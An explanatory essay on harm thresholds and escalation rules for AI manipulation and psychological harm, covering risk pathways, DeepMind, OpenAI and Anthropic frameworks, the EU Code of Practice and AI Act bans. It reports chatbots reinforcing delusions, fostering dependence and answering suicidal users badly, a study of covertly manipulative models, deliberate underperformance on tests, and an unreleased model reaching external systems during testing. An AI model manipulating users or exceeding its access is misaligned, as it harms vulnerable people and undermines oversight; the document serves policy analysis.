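# Harm thresholds and escalation criteria for manipulation and psychological harm from AI

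## Manipulation, psychological harm and what a threshold does

A harm threshold for artificial intelligence is a stated level of ability, evidence or harm at which someone must act. Developers write some thresholds into their safety policies, and legislators write others into law. Escalation often follows, which means passing a case to someone with more authority or means to act, such as a human reviewer, a regulator or the police. Such rules are fairly easy to draft for an explosion or a data breach, but harder for manipulation and damage to mental health, which chatbots and similar systems can cause over weeks without any single message looking alarming.

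### Manipulation and its neighbours

Persuasion, the broadest term in this area, covers any attempt to change beliefs or behaviour through communication, fair or unfair. Rational persuasion offers reasons and evidence that the listener can inspect and reject. Coercion forcibly removes the listener's options, and deception deliberately creates a false belief. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar et al., 2026), a Google DeepMind study, treats deception as a special case of manipulation and coercion as separate from it.

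Philosophers disagree about what manipulation is. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018), revised in 2026, sorts most accounts into three families: influence that bypasses reason, influence by trickery, and influence by pressure short of coercion. Each family faces counterexamples. If manipulation must be hidden, nagging and guilt trips are excluded, since the target usually knows what is happening. If it must involve trickery, emotional blackmail is excluded. Defining it as pressure includes emotional blackmail but leaves out subtle misdirection. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) defines manipulation as influencing people "without their full awareness or understanding", which is hard to apply to open manipulation, such as a companion chatbot pleading with a lonely user not to log off.

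A workable definition of manipulation for setting thresholds is influence that deceives people, exploits their weaknesses or bypasses their judgment, rather than giving them reasons. This is close to a definition that the philosopher Joel Rudinow proposed in 1978. It does not explain what the alternatives have in common, which philosophers may object to but regulators can probably accept. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the legal scholar Cass Sunstein argues that an approximate definition is enough for a legal right against manipulation, provided it picks out the proper targets. There will still be marginal cases. *An Elusive Concept* (Cohen, 2025) locates manipulation in relation to rational persuasion, deception and coercion, and Cohen's wider theory has no clear boundary between manipulative and ordinary influence.

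### When distress becomes harm

Psychological harm is lasting or serious damage to a person's mental health or functioning, rather than passing upset. Psychotherapy researchers have had to draw a similar line, because therapy also works through conversation and is often painful before it helps. Duggan, Parry and colleagues (2014), in *The recording of adverse events from psychological treatments in clinical trials*, define harm as a sustained deterioration that the treatment directly caused. They chose "sustained" to exclude the temporary discomfort that psychological change often involves.

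That word excludes many bad experiences. *How Does Therapy Harm?* cites a survey by Rozental and colleagues in which 50.9% of 564 clients in a low-intensity form of cognitive behavioural therapy reported some adverse experience. It also cites a survey by Crawford and colleagues in which 5% of 14,587 patients receiving psychotherapy from Britain's National Health Service reported "lasting bad effects". The treatments and questions differed, so the figures aren't directly comparable, but a rule triggered by any bad experience would have applied to about half the clients in the first survey.

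Fearnley, Cairns and colleagues (2025), in *Risk of What?*, prefer the lower threshold. They count any emotional or mental suffering as psychological harm, including temporary frustration, sadness and anger, because they think a stricter test, such as a diagnosis, would not reflect what users experience. A separate risk assessment is then used to decide how much of this harm is acceptable. This approach suits engineers judging a whole product, but it is less useful to a reviewer assessing a single conversation, who needs the definition itself to distinguish temporary distress from a breakdown. Any threshold is also a choice, because mental health has no obvious natural cut-off; the WHO's *Mental health* (2025) describes it as "a complex continuum".

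The definition includes "or serious" because some grave events, such as suicide attempts, can be brief. The trial protocol *Transdiagnostic metacognitive therapy compared to disorder-specific cognitive behavioral therapy for anxiety disorders* accepts a temporary rise in distress as normal but requires therapists to report any suicide attempt, self-harm or hospital admission as soon as they discover it. *Adverse effects of psychotherapy* adds that severe events need attention whatever their cause.

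Cause is the weak point in the clinical definition. Duggan and colleagues concede that separating the effect of treatment from the course of the illness or from life events is "probably impossible" in an individual patient. Randomised trials can do this for groups, and they sometimes find harm. In the Cambridge Somerville Youth Trial, delinquent youths received either five years of supportive counselling or whatever existing services offered. Researchers who traced them 30 years after the trial ended found no benefit in 59% of the matched pairs. In the other 41%, the counselled youths had done worse, with problems including earlier deaths, mental disorder, alcoholism and reoffending. Those who had received the most help fared worst. Yet the children and their parents had told the researchers how much they appreciated the counselling. A user's appreciation of a chatbot is therefore weak evidence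 that it is doing no harm. Because cause is so hard to establish in one person, a threshold is easier to apply if the definition of harm leaves cause out and treats it as a separate question.

### Four risk pathways

A risk pathway is the chain of steps from an AI system's design or use to a harm. The four pathways below differ in who intends what and where someone could interrupt them.

In misuse, a person who wants something from someone else, such as money or a vote, instructs a model to write messages or hold a conversation. The target reads the result without knowing its purpose and acts against their own interests. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes malicious actors who manipulate people into harmful decisions in this way, and political actors who may use AI to spread extremist views. The victim may never have used a chatbot, so a safeguard that monitors only the user's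 wellbeing would miss the harm.

With engagement-driven design, the chain starts inside a company, where managers pick a measure of success, perhaps minutes per day. Engineers or an automated system try out variants of the product and keep whichever raise the number. Some variants raise it by being more useful, while others exploit loneliness or people's reluctance to abandon something they have put hours into. Some users develop emotional dependence, an attachment to an AI system at the expense of relationships, wellbeing or obligations. Megan Garcia alleged something like this in a 2024 lawsuit against Character.ai, whose chatbots play characters. As Fearnley and colleagues recount the suit, Garcia's 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer III, became obsessed with a chatbot, grew isolated and more depressed, and died by suicide. The company denied the allegations.

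Perhaps nobody at such a company intends to manipulate anyone. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy considers an algorithm that picks interface elements because they increase engagement, and ends up with ones that would count as manipulation if a person had chosen them. One could conclude that manipulation doesn't require intent, or that it does and the algorithm therefore doesn't manipulate. The philosopher Michael Klenk takes an intermediate position, defining manipulation as influence exerted with no regard for whether the method reveals reasons to the target. A related view faults the designers for taking too little care. A threshold can avoid this dispute by using the either/or definition above, which depends on how the influence works and not on anyone's state of mind.

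Unintended reinforcement does not require a bad actor or a commercial motive. A user might suggest, for example, that a run of coincidences is a message. The model builds each reply on the conversation so far, accepts the idea as a premise and elaborates on it. The user returns with a stronger version, and the model elaborates on that. Friends who might have objected hear less and less about it. Emotional dependence can grow in the same way, through replies that would each look kind and reasonable to an outside reader. The user's existing mental health matters a lot. Gomez, Harré and colleagues (2026) point out in *Stress-testing AI incident escalation* that a chatbot that reinforces delusional thinking poses a different kind of risk when the user already has psychosis.

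In the pathway of poor crisis response, a person who is already suicidal, psychotic or starving tells the model so or hints at it. The model misses the hint, supplies something dangerous or answers coldly, and a chance when help might have worked is lost. Fearnley and colleagues cite tests by the Center for Countering Digital Hate in which ChatGPT, Snapchat's My AI and Google's Bard promoted eating disorders in response to 23% of the prompts. Those systems are now old, and the prompts were designed to probe for harmful responses. Fearnley and colleagues also describe a reply from Google's Gemini that told a user to "please die" after a true-or-false question about households led by grandparents. The same words could do far more damage to someone already thinking of suicide. Failing to help can also be a harm on this pathway, much as Duggan and colleagues count withholding or delaying a beneficial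 treatment among the ways therapy harms. Since the crisis would have existed without the AI, the fair comparison is with what a competent reply would have achieved.

### The parts of an escalation rule

To turn concern about any of these pathways into a duty, a rule must define the harm, identify data that can be used to detect it, set a trigger, name a person who must act, and specify what that person must do.

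A British trial in 2012 had all of them. It tested a course of education and problem-solving for adults with personality disorder. The relevant harms were overdoses, self-harm and suicide attempts. The data were counts of these events among treated and untreated participants. Only the trial's monitoring committee could compare the two groups, because no other oversight body knew who had received the treatment. That committee noticed more events among the treated participants and alerted the steering committee. The trigger for stopping was that the steering committee could not rule out the treatment as the cause. It stopped recruitment and treatment without waiting for proof, while researchers went on collecting follow-up data. Duggan and colleagues believe no UK trial of a psychological therapy had stopped recruiting for this reason before.

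They then checked 82 trials funded by the National Institute for Health Research and found incomplete rules. None of the 14 completed psychological trials mentioned an adverse event in its final report. There may have been no adverse events, or researchers may have failed to recognise them, or recorded them but left them out of the report. Many protocols also took their definitions from guidelines for drug trials. Of the psychological protocols that listed adverse events, 39% included birth defects, while only a few mentioned self-harm or distress.

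Gomez and colleagues found the same dependence of one part on another when they tried their own escalation framework on ten AI incidents. Nobody can score an undefined harm, an unscored harm cannot reach a trigger, and a trigger that needs data no one holds will never fire. Severity scales, which are ordered levels for how bad a harm is, come between the definition and the trigger and have their own difficulties. Deciding who must act is also difficult, because developers hold nearly all the early data on most AI harms and, in Gomez and colleagues' judgment, have the least institutional incentive to report it. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025) therefore treats who submits reports, who receives them and what action follows as separate design choices.

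Company policies often specify only part of a rule. Anthropic's *Our approach to understanding and addressing AI harms* (2025) separates psychological impacts from impacts on individual autonomy. This is sensible because manipulation can damage autonomy without harming mental health. The document lists factors for staff to weigh, including likelihood, scale, duration and causality, and describes responses ranging from modifying prompts to blocking accounts, but it does not state which level of harm triggers which response.

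### Ability, tendency and outcome

A trigger can be based on what a model can do when someone tries to make it manipulate, how often it manipulates without being told to, or what happens to people as a result. These are easily confused, and Akbulut and colleagues designed their study to distinguish them. They ran nine experiments with 10,101 participants in the UK, the US and India, on questions of public policy, finance and health, using Google's Gemini 3 Pro. Some participants talked with a model that had a hidden goal and was told to use particular manipulative tactics. Others talked with a model that had the hidden goal but was not told to manipulate and was told not to deceive. A control group read information cards that also favoured one side.

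The researchers counted the manipulative tactics in the conversations and measured whether participants changed their beliefs or took actions with real stakes, including committing money. How often the model used the tactics did not consistently predict whether they worked, so a model that rarely uses them may still manipulate people effectively.

The study does not directly measure the harms that a threshold is meant to prevent. Even when the model was not told to manipulate, it had a covert goal, which is closer to misuse than to ordinary conversation. The study also counts changes produced by fair arguments as successes. Because no ethics board would let researchers inflict serious harm, they must use a changed belief or a small payment as a proxy. Akbulut and colleagues distinguish process harm, the affront to a person's reasoning that they find in every act of manipulation, from outcome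 harm, which occurs only if the attempt succeeds and the change is bad for the target. A developer can test for process harm before release, but serious outcome harm mostly appears afterwards.

### Incidents, hazards and harms without a date

Regulators need terms for both actual and potential harm, and the OECD, an intergovernmental organisation of mostly wealthy countries, supplied a widely used pair. *Defining AI Incidents and Related Terms* (Perset and Aranda, 2024) defines an AI incident as an event, circumstance or series of events in which the development, use or malfunction of AI systems leads, directly or indirectly, to harm. The harm may be to people's health, the running of critical infrastructure, legally protected rights, property, communities or the environment. Harm to health expressly includes psychological harm. An AI hazard is the same kind of occurrence when it "could plausibly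 lead" to an incident. The OECD's later work on reporting, *Towards a common reporting framework for AI incidents* (Perset, Aranda and Rispal, 2025), keeps both definitions.

A near miss is an event that could have caused harm but did not. For example, a chatbot encourages a suicidal user, but a flatmate happens to walk in before the user comes to harm. Perset and Aranda classify near misses as hazards, so an organisation that collects only incidents would not record this one.

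Some harm does not fit well under either "incident" or "hazard". Gomez and colleagues use the term "standing condition" for a continuing harm that is spread over many people, with no clear start, end or single incident. Mild emotional dependence across a large population of users would be an example. It is not a hazard, because the harm is already happening. The OECD's phrase "series of events" partly covers it, and Perset and Aranda accept that small incidents can add up to a serious one, but a person filling in an incident form would still have no date or event to enter. A trigger based on the existence of such harm would be active permanently, while one that requires a distinct event might never be activated.

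### An invented case and five views

The following case is invented. An adult talks with a general-purpose chatbot for hours each night over six weeks. The user comes to believe that the chatbot has given them a secret mission. They drop their friends and spend their savings on the mission. They threaten no one. In the sixth week they mention, for the first time, that they do not want to live.

Most of this case is unintended reinforcement, and the last week adds the risk of a poor crisis response. Nobody has misused the system. The conversation would not show whether engagement-driven design played a part, because that depends on facts about the product. Under the OECD's definitions, the early weeks look like a hazard and the later weeks like an incident, though people could reasonably disagree about which night the hazard became an incident. Only the company has the whole conversation,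 while the friends know only that someone has stopped replying and bank staff could at most notice the withdrawals.

There are five views of what should trigger action, and the test for each is whether someone who followed it would act in this case, and in which week. The first is that developers should act when tests show that a model has become able to manipulate people to a degree they specified in advance. The second is that the trigger should be serious harm as statutes define it. The third is that companies should act on warning signs in an individual conversation, such as a growing delusion or a mention of suicide. The fourth is that an unusual rise in the rates of harm across all users should trigger a response, even if no single case would. The fifth is that special thresholds should be few and narrow, with nearly everything else left to existing rules for products and professional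 conduct.

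## First view: act when a model becomes able to manipulate

A capability threshold is a level of model ability at which a developer promises extra safeguards. Developers of the most advanced models already have such thresholds for biological weapons, and supporters of the first view want one for manipulation too. Developers would test each new model before release, and if it reached the threshold, they would have to add safeguards or withhold it.

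### The case for acting on ability

The main advantage of this view is that it allows action before anyone is hurt, whereas a rule based on harm applies only after someone has been. Acting early matters because some releases are hard to reverse. If a developer publishes a model's weights (the numbers that training produces and that determine its behaviour), anyone can copy them and remove the safeguards, and the developer cannot get the copies back. Tests before release may therefore be the last point at which one organisation still controls what happens to the model.

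Tests of ability also avoid much of the difficulty of establishing cause, because experimenters can randomly assign people to talk with a model or not. Google DeepMind has used such experiments to measure effects on beliefs and small financial decisions. The tests don't require anyone to read users' private conversations, and they also cover victims of misuse who never use the chatbot themselves.

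Managers also have reasons to interpret a worrying result generously once their company has spent a great deal on a model and announced its launch. A threshold they published earlier makes a generous interpretation more embarrassing and perhaps harder, depending on how precisely they worded it.

### Google DeepMind's threshold

Google DeepMind adopted a manipulation threshold in September 2025. *Strengthening our Frontier Safety Framework* (Flynn, King and Dragan, 2025) presented it as a way to put the company's earlier manipulation research into practice. The threshold's wording is much narrower than the description in Axios' *Google AI risk document spotlights risk of models resisting shutdown* (2025), which said the new category covered models so persuasive that they could change users' beliefs.

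Under version 3.1 of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), a model reaches "harmful manipulation level 1 (exploratory)" when it can "systematically and substantially change beliefs and behavior in identified high stakes contexts". The change must happen over the course of interactions with the model, whether in single messages or long conversations. It must also be reasonable to expect "additional expected harm at severe scale" as a result. A model would not qualify if it often changed minds but only about trivial matters, or if it only occasionally talked somebody into a disastrous investment.

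The word "additional" refers to a comparison with a world without generative AI:

added harm = expected harm with the model − expected harm without any generative AI

Expected harm here means harm weighted by its probability. If staff compared each model only with its predecessor, manipulative ability could grow through a series of small steps, none of them alarming. A fixed baseline counts the whole increase, but nobody can observe the baseline world any longer, so experimenters have to approximate it with a control group, such as the one in Google DeepMind's study.

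The company acts before a model reaches the critical level. Before the first external release of a new frontier model, staff run "early warning evaluations", which test its abilities against specific threat scenarios. They also set an alert threshold, meant to warn them if a model might reach the critical level before the next full assessment. When a model reaches the alert threshold, staff judge how close it is to the critical level, involving outside experts "as needed", and draw up a response plan. In most cases, the plan would be to apply safeguards. If staff conclude that the model is still far from the critical level and the risk is acceptable, they may just update the alert threshold. That is sensible if they set it too low, but a company under commercial pressure could misuse the option, and outsiders might not find out.

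A model that reaches the critical level can still be released. Staff first develop safeguards, which may include further training, monitoring, account moderation, user verification and detection of jailbreaks (prompts that get around a model's restrictions). They test the safeguards and write a safety case, an evidence-based argument that the remaining risk is acceptable. An internal governance body must accept the safety case before external release.

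When staff judge the remaining risk, they may consider what other public models can do. If a rival's model is equally manipulative and has weaker safeguards, they may conclude that releasing their own adds little danger. This comparison is in tension with the threshold, which staff measure against a world without generative AI. If several developers reason this way, each can justify releasing a manipulative model by pointing to the others.

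The framework also recommends how securely a company should protect a model's weights at each critical level. For manipulation it recommends "security level 2+", which is the second level of a scale from the research organisation RAND plus protection against insiders and well-resourced non-state groups. It recommends level 4 for models that could fully automate AI research. Google DeepMind gives two reasons for the lower level: harm from manipulation would develop more slowly, and society can defend itself against large-scale misuse, so very costly security is not worth the loss to innovation. This is plausible for propaganda, which journalists and election officials can expose while a campaign is under way. It is less convincing for a lonely person whose main social defence is a few friends, if part of the harm is losing those friends. The recommendation could still be right, since it concerns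 stolen weights, but the same reasoning would not justify weaker safeguards for ordinary users.

Google DeepMind's November 2025 safety report on Gemini 3 Pro concluded that the model had not reached the manipulation level. The framework has no lower level for manipulation. Version 3.1 introduced "tracked capability levels" for harm that is significant but not severe, but the company has set them only for weapons and for misaligned AI systems, which pursue goals their developers did not intend. It may add others later. *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, a review by a team member at the research organisation GovAI, welcomes the tracked levels but criticises the lack of outside accountability. The reviewer could not tell from the framework when experts would become involved, who could block a release or what would happen if internal teams disagreed.

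### Why OpenAI dropped persuasion

OpenAI has moved in the other direction. Its first Preparedness Framework, from December 2023, tracked persuasion alongside cybersecurity, weapons and model autonomy, and graded each risk as low, medium, high or critical. A model would be graded critical for persuasion if it could convince almost anyone to act against their natural interest. The company promised to release only models that it graded medium or lower with safeguards in place. In 2024 it graded GPT-4o medium for persuasion.

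The April 2025 version of OpenAI's framework removed persuasion as a tracked category. Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Risk Identification* (2025) lists biological and chemical threats, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement as the tracked categories that remained. OpenAI said it would handle persuasion outside the framework, through its rules for model behaviour, restrictions on political campaigning and lobbying, and investigations into misuse. The new version also reserved tracked categories for risks that were plausible, measurable, severe, new, and either instantaneous or irremediable. Manipulation fits the last condition badly, because it usually takes time and people can often recover from it. Under the new framework, no level of persuasive ability would delay a release, although OpenAI had not declared persuasion harmless.

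OpenAI (2026) returned to manipulation in its *Frontier Governance Framework*, published in May 2026 to explain how the company meets new laws in California and the EU. The Preparedness Framework remains the foundation. The new document defines harmful manipulation as the strategic distortion of human behaviour and gives influence operations and election interference as examples. It describes three tiers of ability each for cyberattacks, weapons and loss of control, but none for manipulation. OpenAI calls its approach to manipulation exploratory and does not yet estimate the probability or severity of the risk, although it does for the other three risks.

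OpenAI argues that monitoring after release is often a better response to manipulation than testing before it. This argument has some merit. An influence operation may consist of thousands of posts that look ordinary individually, and investigators detect it from the coordination between accounts, which a test of the model would not reveal. But monitoring works only on services that the company runs, so it would miss a stolen model. It also lacks the early warning that made capability thresholds attractive.

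OpenAI's safety rules may change again. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026) reports that in August 2026 the company announced it was rewriting them after an unreleased model had accessed external systems during cyber testing. That incident concerned hacking, so it gives no particular reason to expect a new persuasion threshold.

### Anthropic's two frameworks

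Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (version effective July 8, 2026) has no manipulation threshold. Its thresholds cover two levels of chemical and biological weapons production, misaligned AI systems in high-stakes settings, and automated research. Manipulation is a supporting consideration. To show that AI systems will not carry out sabotage, for example, a developer might offer evidence that the systems do not tend to deceive or manipulate users. Anthropic says it wants the policy to focus on catastrophic risks, and that its usage policy and research on societal impacts address other concerns.

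Anthropic's Frontier Compliance Framework, published in December 2025 to meet legal requirements, describes a tiered system for evaluating risks, including harmful manipulation. So both Anthropic and OpenAI leave manipulation out of the policies that express their own priorities but include it in the documents they wrote for regulators. This could reflect reluctance, or an honest judgment that manipulation belongs in a different class from a pandemic.

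Even if the main policy had such a threshold, it might not guarantee a pause. Since February 2026, Anthropic has separated what it plans to do by itself from what it recommends for the industry, and it will not commit to following those recommendations unilaterally. It argues that if careful developers stopped while others continued, the least careful would set the pace. The argument applies to manipulation at least as well as to weapons, because a user who finds one chatbot too restrained can switch to another in minutes.

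### The European Code of Practice

The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice makes capability thresholds for manipulation part of a regulatory regime. Companies sign it voluntarily to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Its safety chapter applies to the most advanced general-purpose models, which the Act describes as having "systemic risk". The chapter's chairs drafted it assuming that only about 5 to 15 companies would fall under it.

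Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* reproduces the official text, which defines harmful manipulation as risks from enabling the "strategic distortion of human behaviour or beliefs". The distortion must target large populations or high-stakes decision-makers, and work through persuasion, deception or personalised targeting. The text highlights conversations with many turns and influence that people cannot reasonably detect, and mentions damage to democracy and fundamental rights, including exploitation based on protected characteristics. This definition is broader than the one used earlier because it can include persuasion that deceives nobody, but narrower because it usually excludes the manipulation of a single private individual.

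The European Partnership for Democracy's *Democracy and Electoral Processes GPAI comment* (2025) calls the language abstract and asks for concrete threats, such as vote suppression. A company can hardly test for a risk before deciding what it would look like, and signatories also seem to have needed help with the language. CADE's *PAI Code of Practice meeting addresses AI risk forecasting and harmful manipulation* describes a European Commission taskforce discussing how to define realistic manipulation scenarios, for instance through chatbots or widely distributed AI-generated content.

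The procedure is more exact than the definition. The European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) requires signatories to treat manipulation as a systemic risk for every model the chapter covers. They must write scenarios, gather outside evidence, test the model, and estimate the probability and severity of harm. They must also define risk tiers based on what models can do, though they may add other measures, such as what a model tends to do. The tiers must be measurable, and at least one must be above the model's current level. Signatories may use different criteria for some other risks if tiers are unsuitable, but not for manipulation. They must also estimate when they will have a model that exceeds the highest tier their models have reached.

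The company then decides whether the risk is acceptable. It must leave a safety margin for weak tests, later improvements in the model and safeguards that users might get around. If the risk is unacceptable, or soon will be, the company must take the necessary steps, which can include withholding the model, restricting access or recalling it. It adds safeguards and repeats the assessment. Before putting a model on the market, it sends a report justifying its decision to the AI Office, the Commission body that oversees these rules.

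The Code lets each company decide where to set its tiers and how much risk is acceptable. Two companies could therefore test equally manipulative models and reach opposite decisions, even if both document them properly. The AI Office can compare their reasons, which is an improvement on purely voluntary policies, but the public will see only summaries. OpenAI's published framework is one such summary, so its lack of manipulation tiers does not prove that the company has none.

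The Code requires testers to try to draw out a model's abilities at least as well as the people who might misuse it, and to guard against models that deliberately underperform. Signatories must normally bring in independent evaluators as well. The Code describes at least 20 business days as suitable for most evaluations, which is generous for many hacking tests but short for studying a relationship that takes months to develop.

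### How much harm is severe

Google DeepMind's definition of the manipulation level does not quantify "severe scale" or list the "high stakes contexts". Its researchers' experiments covered public policy, finance and health, which may indicate the contexts it means. The GovAI reviewer found a similar problem with weapons, where the framework does not explain how significant harm differs from severe harm in practice.

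This vagueness could affect whether a model is judged to have reached the level. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a model talks with 20 million people and leads one in 200 of them to make a ruinous financial decision that they would not otherwise have made. Most of us would call harm to 100,000 people severe, yet an effect on one person in 200 hardly sounds like a "substantial" change in behaviour. One evaluator could look at the total and conclude that the model had reached the level, while another could look at the proportion and conclude that it had not.

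A numerical threshold would also leave some cases unresolved. OpenAI's examples of severe harm include a model contributing to more than 50 deaths, or to $1 billion of damage or losses, from a single incident. These figures suit a chemical attack, but the deaths of individual users in different cities over several months would be difficult to present as one incident, however many there were.

Google DeepMind replies that research on manipulation as a severe risk is at an early stage, and that risk assessment will often involve some subjective analysis. This is a fair defence of the word "exploratory". A precise figure chosen today might well be arbitrary, and a company that missed some harm because of it would have done worse than one using judgment. Still, even without defining severe harm, the company could state which experimental result would trigger the alert, such as a given difference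 in how many people committed money between participants who talked with the model and the control group. Outsiders could then check whether a model had passed that threshold, even while experts disagreed about where it should be.

### Harm to a model's own users

A more basic limitation is that Google DeepMind's threshold concerns misuse, which the company defines as threat actors using a model's critical capabilities to cause harm. This clearly covers only the first of the four risk pathways described earlier. No threat actor is involved when a chatbot reinforces a delusion or answers a suicidal user badly. Engagement-driven design does involve people with a motive, but they work for the company, and the definition presumably wasn't meant to include them. The framework's separate rules on misalignment do not cover these cases either, because the relevant level concerns a model that might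 undermine human control.

The developers reply that these frameworks were never meant to do everything. Google DeepMind describes its framework as a complement to wider responsibility practices, which may lead to stricter safeguards than the framework requires. Anthropic and OpenAI likewise point to usage policies, rules for model behaviour and monitoring. This division of work is reasonable, since a committee that reviews pandemic risks is probably not the best body to judge whether a companion chatbot is too clingy. But it also implies that capability thresholds, as they now exist, do not protect most of the people who might suffer psychological harm. Their protection then depends on whether the other policies have triggers of their own, and Anthropic's published list of factors for weighing harms, for example, includes none.

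Capability seems like the wrong measure for a threshold on unintended harm. A model that can hold a long, warm and attentive conversation has much of what it needs to deepen a delusion, and also what it needs to be a good tutor, so a threshold set on that ability would apply to nearly every modern chatbot. Models differ more usefully in how they tend to behave. Testers could simulate a user whose beliefs grow stranger over many sessions and count how often the model elaborates on them instead of questioning them.

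The Code leaves some room for this. Companies may add tendencies to their tiers, and public mental health is among the examples they must consider when they look for further systemic risks. The legal obstacle is that a systemic risk must be specific to the capabilities of the most advanced models, as Future of Life Institute's copy of the text shows. A company could argue that encouraging delusions is not a systemic risk because much weaker chatbots can do it too. The Commission's taskforce has at least begun to look beyond pre-release tests. CADE's *EU GPAI taskforce discusses systemic risks and copyright transparency* reports that at a meeting on 17 July the AI Office discussed how information about real-world use could complement these tests.

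### The invented case under the first view

In the invented case of the user with a secret mission, a developer following Google DeepMind's framework would make the key decision before the first week. If staff had tested the model and found it below the manipulation level, its manipulation risk would count as acceptable under the framework, and nothing this user said would change that.

Even if the model had reached the level, the outcome might not have been very different. The company would have added safeguards against people who use the model to manipulate others. This user is not trying to get around restrictions or deceive anyone, so account moderation and jailbreak detection would find nothing. Further training might have made the model less inclined to encourage grand beliefs, but only as a side effect. The lost savings and the danger to the user's health are high stakes for one person,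 but they are not harm at severe scale, and no threat actor caused them.

The case doesn't fit the Code's definition of manipulation either, since nobody is targeting a large population or a powerful official. A company that chose to treat public mental health as a systemic risk might use the case as evidence in its next assessment, which could improve a later model. But the first view prompts no action for this user in any of the six weeks.

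A supporter could reply that thresholds were designed for models, not individual emergencies, and that a tier based on tendency might have kept this model off the market until it stopped reinforcing delusions. That would have helped more than any intervention in the sixth week. But it would change the trigger from ability to tendency, and even a model that passed such a test would sometimes fail with a real person. The company would still need a rule for how to respond when the user first mentions not wanting to live.

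## Second view: act when the law's standard of serious harm is met

On the second view, legislators decide how much harm is too much, regulators enforce that standard, and courts settle disputes about it. Much of the view's appeal is that a company cannot remove a legal standard on its own, whereas OpenAI needed no one's permission to drop persuasion from its Preparedness Framework in 2025.

### The case for a legal standard

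Anyone can read a statute, including the users it protects, and it binds careful and careless companies alike. Anthropic argues that if one developer paused alone, the least careful developers would set the pace. That argument is much weaker when every company in a market has to follow the same rule.

Outsiders also decide whether a company has complied. Under the EU's AI Act, anyone with grounds to suspect a breach can complain to a regulator. A company that breaks one of the Act's bans risks a fine of up to €35 million or 7% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the Act in July, requires the AI Office to publish its decisions against the companies it supervises, including their names and any penalties. Those companies can challenge their fines before the EU's Court of Justice. A company that misapplies its own framework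 faces no comparable process.

Legal standards can also protect a model's own users, whom capability thresholds mostly don't cover. The Act's bans on manipulation can apply even when there is no threat actor and the harm is not on the scale of a disaster.

### The EU's bans on manipulation and exploitation

Article 5 of the AI Act, in force since February 2025, prohibits certain uses of AI. Article 5(1)(a) deals with manipulation in general and Article 5(1)(b) with the exploitation of particular groups. The European Commission explained both in guidelines published in February 2025. The guidelines are non-binding and every case needs its own assessment, according to *Prohibited practices*, a page by Germany's Federal Network Agency (Bundesnetzagentur).

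Article 5(1)(a) applies to companies that sell, supply or use an AI system. To find a breach, a regulator must establish several things, including that the system uses subliminal, deceptive or "purposefully manipulative" techniques. Under the Commission's reading of "purposefully", the ban can apply even if nobody at the company intended the manipulation. For example, a model may pick up manipulative techniques from its training data, or learn them because human raters rewarded the results. The Commission makes an exception for manipulation that is "merely incidental", provided the company has taken appropriate steps against any significant harm that is reasonably likely. It is similarly lenient towards chatbots that sometimes invent facts.

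It is unclear how this applies to a chatbot that agrees with a user's increasingly strange ideas. If raters rewarded agreeable answers, the behavior looks learned rather than incidental. But the company could argue that it never trained the model to endorse delusions, and that the endorsements were an accidental result of making it pleasant to talk to.

The technique must also have the aim or effect of "materially distorting" someone's behaviour. This means that it appreciably impairs their ability to make an informed decision, and they make a decision they would not otherwise have made. Regulators normally consider how an average member of the targeted group would respond, a test borrowed from consumer law. That test suits advertisements better than a conversation tailored to one person, so the Commission also allows regulators to consider the effect on a specific individual.

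There must also be a plausible causal link between the technique and the behaviour, and between the behaviour and the harm. Regulators consider whether the company could reasonably have foreseen the harm and what it did to prevent it. The guidelines excuse a company that could not have known that events in a user's life would make that user depressed. A plausible link is still much easier to show than the proof of cause that clinicians struggle to find in an individual patient.

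Finally, the behaviour must cause "significant harm" or be reasonably likely to. The Act does not define this phrase. The Commission suggests weighing:

- how severe the harm is, including how different kinds of harm combine;
- the context and any cumulative effects;
- the number of people affected and the intensity of the effects;
- the vulnerability of those people;
- how long the harm lasts and whether it is reversible.

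Lasting or irreversible harm will typically qualify as serious, while brief and reversible effects may not unless they happen often. This is close to the earlier distinction between psychological harm and passing upset. The Commission expressly includes psychological harm and notes that it can build up over time without being obvious, but concedes that it is difficult to measure.

The guidelines' examples are helpful at the extremes. A companion app that makes users emotionally dependent and encourages addiction-like use could cause significant harm, including suicidal behaviour. A companion app that is engaging but unlikely to create unhealthy attachment remains lawful. A wellbeing chatbot would break the ban if it led users to exercise without rest or water and a heart attack was foreseeable, whatever its makers intended. A chatbot that used subliminal techniques to help people stop smoking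 would not break it, because the health benefit outweighs the temporary discomfort. Most disputes will probably concern products between the two companion apps, and the guidelines do not specify how much attachment is unhealthy.

Article 5(1)(b) protects people whose age, disability or specific social or economic situation makes them vulnerable. A regulator does not have to show that the system impaired their ability to make an informed decision, because these people may already find manipulation harder to resist. A teenager may qualify because of age, and an adult with a lasting mental illness may qualify because disability includes long-term mental impairments. Loneliness does not count because anyone may experience it, so an adult who is isolated after a divorce does not qualify. However, a company that exploits lonely users could still breach Article 5(1)(a).

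A broad ban can still be weak in practice. The fines for violating these bans are the Act's highest, so the Commission wants regulators to interpret the bans narrowly. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act* found no announced enforcement of Article 5 a year after it took effect, and described supervision as highly fragmented.

The July 2026 amendments partly address the fragmentation. The AI Office now has exclusive responsibility for most systems whose provider also developed the underlying general-purpose model, according to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026). That should cover the largest developers' main chatbots, but a small companion app that runs on another company's model generally stays with national regulators. The amendments also added bans on AI systems that produce non-consensual intimate images or child sexual abuse material, which took effect on 2 December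 2026. Those bans have a simpler and more concrete test than any yet found for manipulation, since a regulator can check whether a system reproducibly generates such images and whether it has adequate safeguards.

### Which incidents companies must report

A reporting duty, unlike a ban, requires companies to tell a regulator when something has gone wrong. Article 3(49) of the AI Act defines a serious incident as an incident or malfunction that directly or indirectly leads to death or serious harm to a person's health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, infringement of EU laws that protect fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment.

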